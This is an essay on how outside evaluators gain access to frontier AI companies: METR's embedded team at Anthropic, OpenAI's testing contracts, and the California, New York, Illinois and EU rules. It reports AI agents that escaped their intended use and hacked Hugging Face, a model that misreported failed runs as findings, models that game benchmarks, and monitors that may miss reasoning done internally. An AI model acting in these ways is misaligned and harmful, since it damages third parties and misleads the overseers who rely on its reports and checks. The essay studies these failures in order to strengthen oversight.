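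METR has accepted tighter limits than these. On 20 October it published a short review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new terms existed, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this at the top of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing, and that its feedback had led to minor changes in wording and method but had not changed their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

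So METR has been willing to work under a full veto as long as readers know about it. But readers learn about the veto only from reviews that the company allowed to appear, so if a company blocked a review entirely, METR might have nowhere to publish the notice. The terms Anthropic announced that October remove this problem for the team they cover, because Anthropic gave up the veto.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

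Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, a place to work, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The team works under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps its other employees, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, away from the team's work.

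Anthropic withholds a few categories of information from evaluators, such as customer data, material covered by lawyer–client privilege, and the architecture of its models. The company says architecture is risky to leak, since evaluators also work with its competitors, and usually has little relevance to risk. It says it will share architectural details, with explicit internal approval, when they are highly relevant.

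This exclusion may matter more than Anthropic suggests. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR singled out architecture as crucial evidence that models had to write down their long reasoning. If a future model could reason at length in its internal computations, monitors that read its written reasoning would miss much of its planning. An evaluator would look first at the architecture to check for this ability. The exception for relevant details could cover such a case, but Anthropic would decide whether it applied.

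METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic has defined.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow study needs, as Anthropic decides | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can require the removal of material in set categories, and the evaluator can publish its opinion of the removal |
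| 3 (METR) | Much of what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | As in tier 2 |

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it decides whether a passage falls into a category it may remove. METR keeps the right to say what level of access it had.

Anthropic's other partnerships are at earlier stages. SecureBio's pilot review of the chemical and biological parts of the February 2026 risk report shows that an evaluator can learn a lot with less access. SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 more pages of material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. However, 春夏冬 notes that the company could veto or redact the result. Anthropic says it will consider broader access for SecureBio after its next review. In the longer run, it wants several organisations to have evaluators inside the company and to publish their own analyses.

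### How the companies came to agree

METR first asked companies directly, inviting them to take part in the *Frontier Risk Report* on terms that made it easy to join and leave. Some access began with individual employees. A member of Anthropic's staff, for example, initiated the three-week placement in which a METR researcher tested the company's internal monitoring. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, METR published a list of the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might require, which gave companies a specific request to accept or refuse.

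In September, after several AI systems had acted against their developers' intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some training to improve safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the companies to slow development. Its proposals included that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

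Amodei called embedding outside evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Each company would want to know that its rivals were also slowing, and the evaluators could check. He compared them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the other companies. That commitment soon drew a similar public promise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor.

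The White House pushed in the same direction without legislating, preferring that the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". Companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarizes it, the pledge doesn't specify how deep the evaluators' access must be or give them a right to publish. Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by paying a firm for a narrow audit and not publishing the result.

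It is hard to say which of these pressures had the most effect. Anthropic made its commitment in the essay, and METR's team began work about a month later. But METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the team may have started so soon because the two organisations knew how to work together.

### What the other companies have agreed to

OpenAI has the longest-running outside testing programme with published contract terms. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that began with the launch of GPT-4, including independent evaluations and expert probing. In independent evaluations, outside groups apply their own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, some groups received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's raw chain of thought. In expert probing, specialists try realistic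 tasks from their own field. One panel worked through biological scenarios with a version of the model that didn't refuse, then scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's experiments rather than repeat them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI estimated the worst a malicious user could do with it by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside groups have the infrastructure for such an experiment. METR and other reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the fine-tuning process in response. It published which recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for declining the rest. Such a review seems a sensible use of limited capacity, although reviewers can check only the experiments the company chose to run.

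The contract excerpts OpenAI published restrict what evaluators can disclose. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its confidential information includes the outputs of any model it hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and the evaluator's own work based on that model. An evaluator who found something alarming in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to publish it. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

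In September, Altman pledged much more than these terms, but the pilots that followed in November looked much narrower than his pledge. OpenAI also proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases.

The other three companies have made smaller commitments. Google and Meta took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but that doesn't bind either company to METR's second round. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such testing can inform officials without informing the public. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in piloting risk assessments. xAI is not on the list, so its agreement with the government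 is the clearest step it has taken.

This uneven record is a weakness of negotiation, which has worked best with companies that already wanted a reputation for safety. An evaluator has little to offer a company that doesn't care about one.

### Willing companies or capable evaluators

In 2024, people at Anthropic and METR disagreed publicly about what was limiting outside evaluation. An Anthropic employee said he knew of no third party that could do a strong audit of the company's safety policy, and pointed out that METR denied having done one. On this view, a promise of outside audits would have been empty. Anthropic was instead asking outside experts for comments and funding new evaluators.

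A critic replied that METR was eager to try auditing, and that its early work had fallen short because of secrecy and poor access. A METR employee similarly said that METR was limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity or expertise. This was especially true of work that would require little labour from METR, such as commenting on a company's draft safety policy or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe.

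Later events mostly support METR's side. When Anthropic agreed to let METR embed people, METR found six to send. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In November 2025 it had said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the coming year.

Evaluators' capacity would matter more if other companies became equally willing to grant access. Teams of six at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would require 24 more people with uncommon skills, unless one team could serve several companies. Apollo and others could supply some of them. Evaluators also need shared methods. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

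### Access that a company can take back

The main objection to negotiated access is that a company can end it whenever it likes. Gyges, who also doubts METR's independence, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison with banking then fails, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor over an unwelcome report. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good, but that it depended on their goodwill and this was not sufficient.

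Supporters of negotiated access largely concede the point about authority, but they reply that withdrawing access has consequences for a company. Anthropic has publicly named METR, described the team's access and said that every frontier company should do the same, so expelling the team would be conspicuous. METR can also say publicly what access it really had, which makes it harder for a company to advertise access while quietly withdrawing it.

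This reply is reasonable for the arrangement at Anthropic, but it doesn't work for the *Frontier Risk Report*, where the silent exit was designed to let a company leave without harm to itself. The reply also assumes that the company would withdraw openly. A company can keep its evaluators but show them less, as Apollo says happened at OpenAI, and outsiders then have to decide which account of the contract to believe.

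The companies have also not yet had much reason to withdraw. The *Frontier Risk Report* found that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, and Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's findings about its research, though it considers them serious. We don't know how a company would treat an evaluator who concluded that it should stop training its best model. The public would most need the evaluator to stay then, but the company would also have its strongest commercial reason to end the agreement.

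Supporters also answer that voluntary access is meant to lead to firmer arrangements. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessment, with clearer standards for what companies must disclose. At the start of December, Amodei published a further essay with five principles for AI safety legislation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal for government support of embedded evaluators ready by 15 December 2026, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. But government support would not necessarily compel companies to grant access, and the objection will stand until companies need someone else's permission to remove their evaluators.

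## The case for making access a legal duty

A law could require companies to give outside evaluators access and stop companies from withdrawing it. Most AI laws don't do this. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but neither state requires them to give outside evaluators access. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. The European Union goes furthest, because its AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

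A company can meet a duty to publish by writing a truthful report about itself, but outside evaluators are guaranteed a chance to check that report only if the company also has a duty to give them access to its models.

### What the Hugging Face investigation could not cover

The break-in at Hugging Face best illustrates why consent may not be enough. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

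OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research study the incident over six days in July and August, and they wrote a 91-page report. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that nothing had required OpenAI to make so much detail public.

But OpenAI also decided what the three could look at. In a 9 September letter to the company, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the operation (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). According to TechSpot, the investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts, which Blumenthal took as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

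An investigator with legal powers could have followed the evidence into those areas. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do so. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

### Companies that refuse, and companies that go first

A legal duty would also reach companies that don't care about a reputation for safety, which negotiation mostly fails to reach. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could dispute them, but it would still have to give evaluators access the following year.

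If the law required every company to hold back new models for outside testing, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Suppose instead that only one company waits 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, before each release, while its rivals release their models at once. A rival's model released on the same day would be four weeks newer. If time horizons double every 105 days, the rival's model would have a horizon about 20% longer, since 2^(28/105) is roughly 1.2. The company would lose less ground if evaluators could work while it made its own final preparations, but by opening up alone it would also risk embarrassing findings that its rivals avoid.

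METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the White House, similarly argued that developers could not ensure on their own that everyone created and followed measurement standards. It quoted one developer's safety policy, in which the company warned that its precautions would protect society only if other companies took similar ones.

A national law puts only the companies it covers on equal terms. At the September hearing, Liu reports, Senator Gary Peters worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits, and Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would allow rogue agents to operate in its economy. The senators were debating whether to slow AI in general. An access duty would delay a company by weeks at most,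 so the worry about China is a weaker objection to it than to a pause.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It followed a broader bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes it as a "very light-touch" law that uses transparency to hold companies accountable.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and keep it current. They must also publish a report on each new model and send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The model report covers third-party evaluations, so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that it used none.

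According to another California Assembly analysis, a committee amended the bill in July 2025 to require annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not include this requirement.

Without it, the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

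SB 53 holds developers to their own published commitments, which could help evaluators. If a developer commits in its framework to having METR review each risk report, the attorney general can enforce that commitment. But the developer can later remove the commitment, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Its deadline for reporting critical incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. However, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act contains no whistleblower protections, so New York lacks one of the main ways California might learn of a breach.

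### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls, and must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

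The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these include unredacted versions of the company's published documents. This gives auditors a substantial legal right to information. An auditor could, for instance, read the passages a company had cut from its public framework and judge whether the cuts hid a failure to comply.

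It is less clear whether the auditor could run a model. "Materials" suggests documents and records, though an auditor might argue that checking a claim about a model's abilities requires access to the model. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, making a model available to a third party mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A company can therefore share an unreleased model with evaluators without triggering the duties that come with deployment, which removes one excuse for refusing access.

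The auditor has no right to publish. The company must post a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). It must also keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026).

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the two may have no other financial interest in each other, and that payment can't depend on the result. Those rules prevent the crudest forms of influence, but a company that received a harsh audit could still hire someone else the next year. The law therefore gives permanent access to auditors in general but not to any particular one.

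### The European Union's code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet those duties by signing and following its voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, signatories must do their own testing of models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and must also let qualified independent evaluators test them. A signatory can skip the outside testing if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days.

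The Code asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means for each model. Charnock and colleagues explain that it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they designed their three access levels to match these standards. A company and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about which standard applies to a given model.

The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible disclosure, and they can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. None of the three American state laws gives an evaluator a comparable right to publish.

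The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has powers that back up the Code. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules against developers. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do this to judge compliance when a company's documents don't give it enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

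| Law or code | Who must get in | To what | When | Who can publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | "Appropriate" access to the model and to information | Before release; further access afterwards | Evaluators of released models, after a delay of normally no more than 30 business days | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
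| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Not applicable | In force since January 2026 | The developer, about itself | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | From 1 January 2027 | The developer, about itself | $1 million, then $3 million |
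| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor chosen by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Every year from 2028 | The developer, in a high-level summary | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are much larger in Europe than in New York. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million, or 3%. In the American states, publicity might matter more than the fine, but it already works on companies that volunteer access, and the purpose of a legal duty is to make the others provide it.

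### Access through the state

Governments can also get access for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute started in 2023 without statutory powers and obtains models by agreement with their developers. When it tested GPT-5.5, it found a way around the safeguards but could not properly test OpenAI's final fix. A legal power to demand the final configuration would have let it do so.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The department's May 2026 agreements extended government testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. At a hearing soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell argued for a strong federal testing system, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

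One reason to want such an apparatus is that, as METR pointed out in its 2025 submission, tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may overlap with classified information. METR suggested that homeland security and nuclear security agencies, which already have this expertise, should help the government's standards body decide what to measure. It also asked for testing to be secure and quick, because slow testing delays the benefits of harmless models and leaves dangerous abilities unsecured for longer.

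The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel answers without a new AI law. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

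The FTC polices unfair or deceptive practices, so it can examine whether a company's public statements about safety were true. This authority gives it a right to information that METR would have to negotiate for, but not a team able to test a frontier model. The FTC also generally has to keep what it collects confidential. Its demands for information are better suited to finding out whether a company misled its customers than to measuring what the company's next model can do.

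### Bills before Congress

Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to a Reuters report republished by Representative Lieu's office. Under a separate discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", large developers would hire "independent verification organizations" licensed and overseen by the federal government, according to DLA Piper.

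*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a bill that sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The bill's text was still private, and Cruz had mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. A duty limited to those threats would leave out much of METR's work, which is mainly about AI agents escaping control. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency and certification of new models.

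Politico published Anthropic's own draft in October 2026. Under it, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters for access because a federal law that displaced Illinois's audits without providing an equivalent would leave evaluators with fewer legal rights than they have now.

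Whether to license evaluators is a harder question than the criticism of Anthropic suggests. Licensing could stop a developer from satisfying an audit duty by hiring a friendly firm with little expertise, but it could also let officials exclude evaluators they dislike. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long warned about AI. Under a licensing system, that dispute would affect who gets access. Published criteria for competence and independence, with a right of appeal, would reduce the risk of unfair exclusion.

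Some senators prefer liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced plans for a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking. Liability gives a company a reason to find its problems before they cause harm, perhaps with outside help. But it may also make the company's lawyers more nervous about letting outsiders document those problems, so liability alone is an unreliable way to secure access.

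### What the evaluators have asked for

METR has been advising governments since June 2023, when it responded to a US consultation on AI accountability. It has also commented on draft federal guidance and, in October 2024, on a proposed rule that would have required developers to report on their most advanced models.

METR was cautious about compulsion in its 2025 submission to the White House. It asked the government to lead the creation of narrow standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities, and to "prepare and consider" other steps in case circumstances warranted them. Above some threshold of scale, those steps would include mandatory reporting of training runs and outside oversight of a developer's safety plans. METR also recommended measuring how much of the companies' own research AI had automated, which an outsider can't do with a public model.

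In September 2026, Painter testified to the U.S. Senate about an incident that METR had investigated from the inside. He told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), he also called for more public disclosure of incidents and of frontier models' capabilities. Senator Andy Kim was concerned that many incidents might never become public. Disclosure rules address that concern, but they leave the company to investigate itself and decide what happened.

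Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, went further at the same hearing. He asked Congress to consider requiring developers to give qualified independent researchers employee-level access to test a model's alignment throughout its development, LaCasse reports. His proposal would make Anthropic's arrangement with METR a general obligation. It would also create demand for the kind of work Apollo does, so it is worth hearing from people who would not be paid for that work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, asked for a right to see incident logs and figures for how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and control research.

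In Europe, METR advises the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control, under a contract that provides a small part of its income, according to METR. Advising a regulator is different from inspecting a company. But Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts, so an evaluator could in principle inspect a company on the Commission's authority, without its invitation.

### Would a duty produce box-ticking?

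Illinois's law is open to this criticism. The auditor assesses whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, as Latham & Watkins puts it, and much of the Act concerns the developer's own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year. Better tests might not solve the problem either. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

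Supporters of a legal duty can answer that the law should guarantee access and let the evaluator decide what to examine. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post by the campaign group Secure AI Now, urges Congress to require regular assessments like METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The post compares this requirement to nuclear regulation, in which an independent body can inspect plants and see proprietary information.

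That would be a better law than one based on a checklist, but it might not reproduce what METR achieved by agreement. METR's pilot let companies leave quietly, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak openly to METR's team. A statute can compel a company to hand over records, but its employees may be much more guarded with an inspector than with an evaluator the company invited. The best arrangement may be a legal minimum that leaves companies free to offer more access.

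### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

Lawmakers have taken this problem seriously. California's draft delayed its audits until 2030 to give what the California Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Illinois allowed less time, roughly a year and a half from enactment, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If too few experts are ready by 2028, general auditing firms may win the work and rely on whatever is easy to check.

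A legal deadline also helps solve the shortage, because evaluators can hire and train people when they know customers will need them. The laws cover only the largest developers, so evaluators would need to find dozens of specialists, a much smaller task than staffing an inspectorate for an ordinary industry.

The EU's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is a poor response to the shortage of evaluators. A developer whose search fails can release the model without outside testing, although it has to take the added uncertainty into account. It would be safer to let the AI Office assign an evaluator, or to require a test later, once an evaluator became available.

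### Can a statute keep up?

In March 2025 METR told the White House that the best models could handle tasks that take a person a little over 30 minutes. By June 2026 it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours, counting cheating as failure. That is around 20 times longer in 15 months, though some of the difference may come from METR's change of task suite. Illinois's audits will begin about 18 months after the state enacted the law requiring them. By then, any test written into such a law could be too easy for the newest models.

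A legislature can avoid this by setting the duty in law and leaving the methods to standards that experts revise. The EU's term "appropriate" works this way, since the state of the art changes as evaluators develop new techniques. METR's proposal for federal measurement standards would divide the work similarly. But flexible wording creates uncertainty. A company can interpret it narrowly, and an evaluator who has two weeks before a release can't wait for a court to decide what it means. Regulators would have to issue guidance often and settle disputes about access within days.

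## The case for evaluation that needs no company's permission

Even with a legal right of access, an evaluator works mostly from records that the company keeps. Some researchers prefer evidence that the company doesn't control, such as tests of commercially available models, surveys of users, satellite images and logs from organisations that AI agents have attacked.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, a 2026 *Noema* essay, the AI auditor Anna August describes a university that hired her to review its chatbot. The chatbot was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but she discovered that it had also been opening students' personal records. The university's engineers had seen this in the access logs and fixed it, but nobody had recorded it as an incident. August concludes that outsiders usually find out about such failures only when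 a system's builders choose to let them.

August wants the law to require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline and admit auditors to their testing environments. But her diagnosis also supports gathering evidence without waiting for a law. A company can end an agreement, narrow its scope or redact a report, but it can't withdraw, narrow or redact evidence that somebody else already holds.

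Independent researchers also have no working relationship with the company to protect. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

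### Testing what anyone can buy

Once a company releases a model, an evaluator can pay to use it like any other customer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether released models could do its own employees' work. Its researchers gave the models real tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by hand. Each task had a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score was the share it met.

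In the first round of *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye still counted this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

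*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported a second round with six models in November, none of which met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading therefore revealed a large difference that the benchmarks had missed, at least on Epoch's kind of work. Epoch published the result eight days after Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2, without needing approval from either model's developer.

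The main practical limit on this kind of evaluation is money. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch built with METR, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), one run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and the AI worked on it for 19 days without human help. Running that task six times, as METR does for each task in its time-horizon tests, would cost $15,600.

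Public access can also disappear. In June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after releasing it, because the US government had ordered it to suspend access and it couldn't filter users by nationality in real time. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that cited Reuters for the shutdown, reported that developers who were still evaluating the model lost access before independent benchmark results were ready. After such a shutdown, evaluators keep the results they have already collected, but nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

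A customer also has to test the model with its safety filters on and usually without its raw chain of thought.

### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. An evaluator can remove its refusals, fine-tune it, read its internal activations and run the same test again years later. METR needed no help from DeepSeek to evaluate DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

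During the July attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial frontier models, but the providers blocked the requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

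Tests of open-weight models mostly show the minimum that frontier models can do. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by some months, so if researchers can fine-tune one to give a novice real help with a dangerous task, the leading companies probably have models that could be fine-tuned to help at least as much. If the attempt fails, researchers learn little about those companies' models. Findings about honesty or deception are even harder to apply to other models, because they depend on how each developer trained its model, and a developer can publish the weights without disclosing the training data.

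### Asking the people who use AI

Surveys can show whether abilities that appear in tests make a difference at work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, which is different from how much faster they did it.

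Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week. She spends 36 hours on her usual work without AI, and four hours using AI to build a data dashboard that would otherwise have taken her 40. Without AI, the same output would have taken 76 hours, so she is 1.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent a week building the dashboard by hand. If it is worth only eight hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen by 10%, from 40 hours of usual work to 44.

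METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, while the median for speed was 3 times. Respondents also estimated a median gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR gave several reasons to doubt these figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it found many participants through its staff's professional networks. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before. Developers in METR's early 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Seven people in the new survey reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions.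 METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Controlled trials would be more reliable, but they are becoming hard to run. METR started a follow-up to its 2025 trial but couldn't get trustworthy data, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even in a control group (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

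Records of finished work avoid the problem of self-report. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software, analyzed 28 million automated workflows, according to an article from the publisher O'Reilly. Overall activity had risen by 59%, but the median team's activity had fallen by 7% on the main branch, the version of the code from which teams usually release. This fits METR's suspicion that people produce much more with AI, but that the value of what they produce doesn't rise as much.

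All this evidence comes from people using commercially available products. Somebody would have to survey staff at OpenAI or Anthropic to learn how much an internal model speeds up research there, and METR recommends that the companies do so. Outsiders could try to reach those employees privately, but they would be asking about confidential work.

### Chips, buildings and money

Data centres are too big to hide, so Epoch AI can map the construction of the largest AI facilities from satellite images and public sources (Epoch AI, 2025). Unlike most other independent evidence, this evidence can arrive early, because a building is visible from above before anyone trains a model in it.

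Researchers can turn such observations into a rough estimate of how much computation a company could use to train a model:

training computation = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A site with 150 megawatts of power can run 100,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that speed over 90 days of training, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But satellites can't show what the chips are doing. If the company used a quarter of them for training and the rest to serve customers, the training total would be about 8 × 10²⁵.

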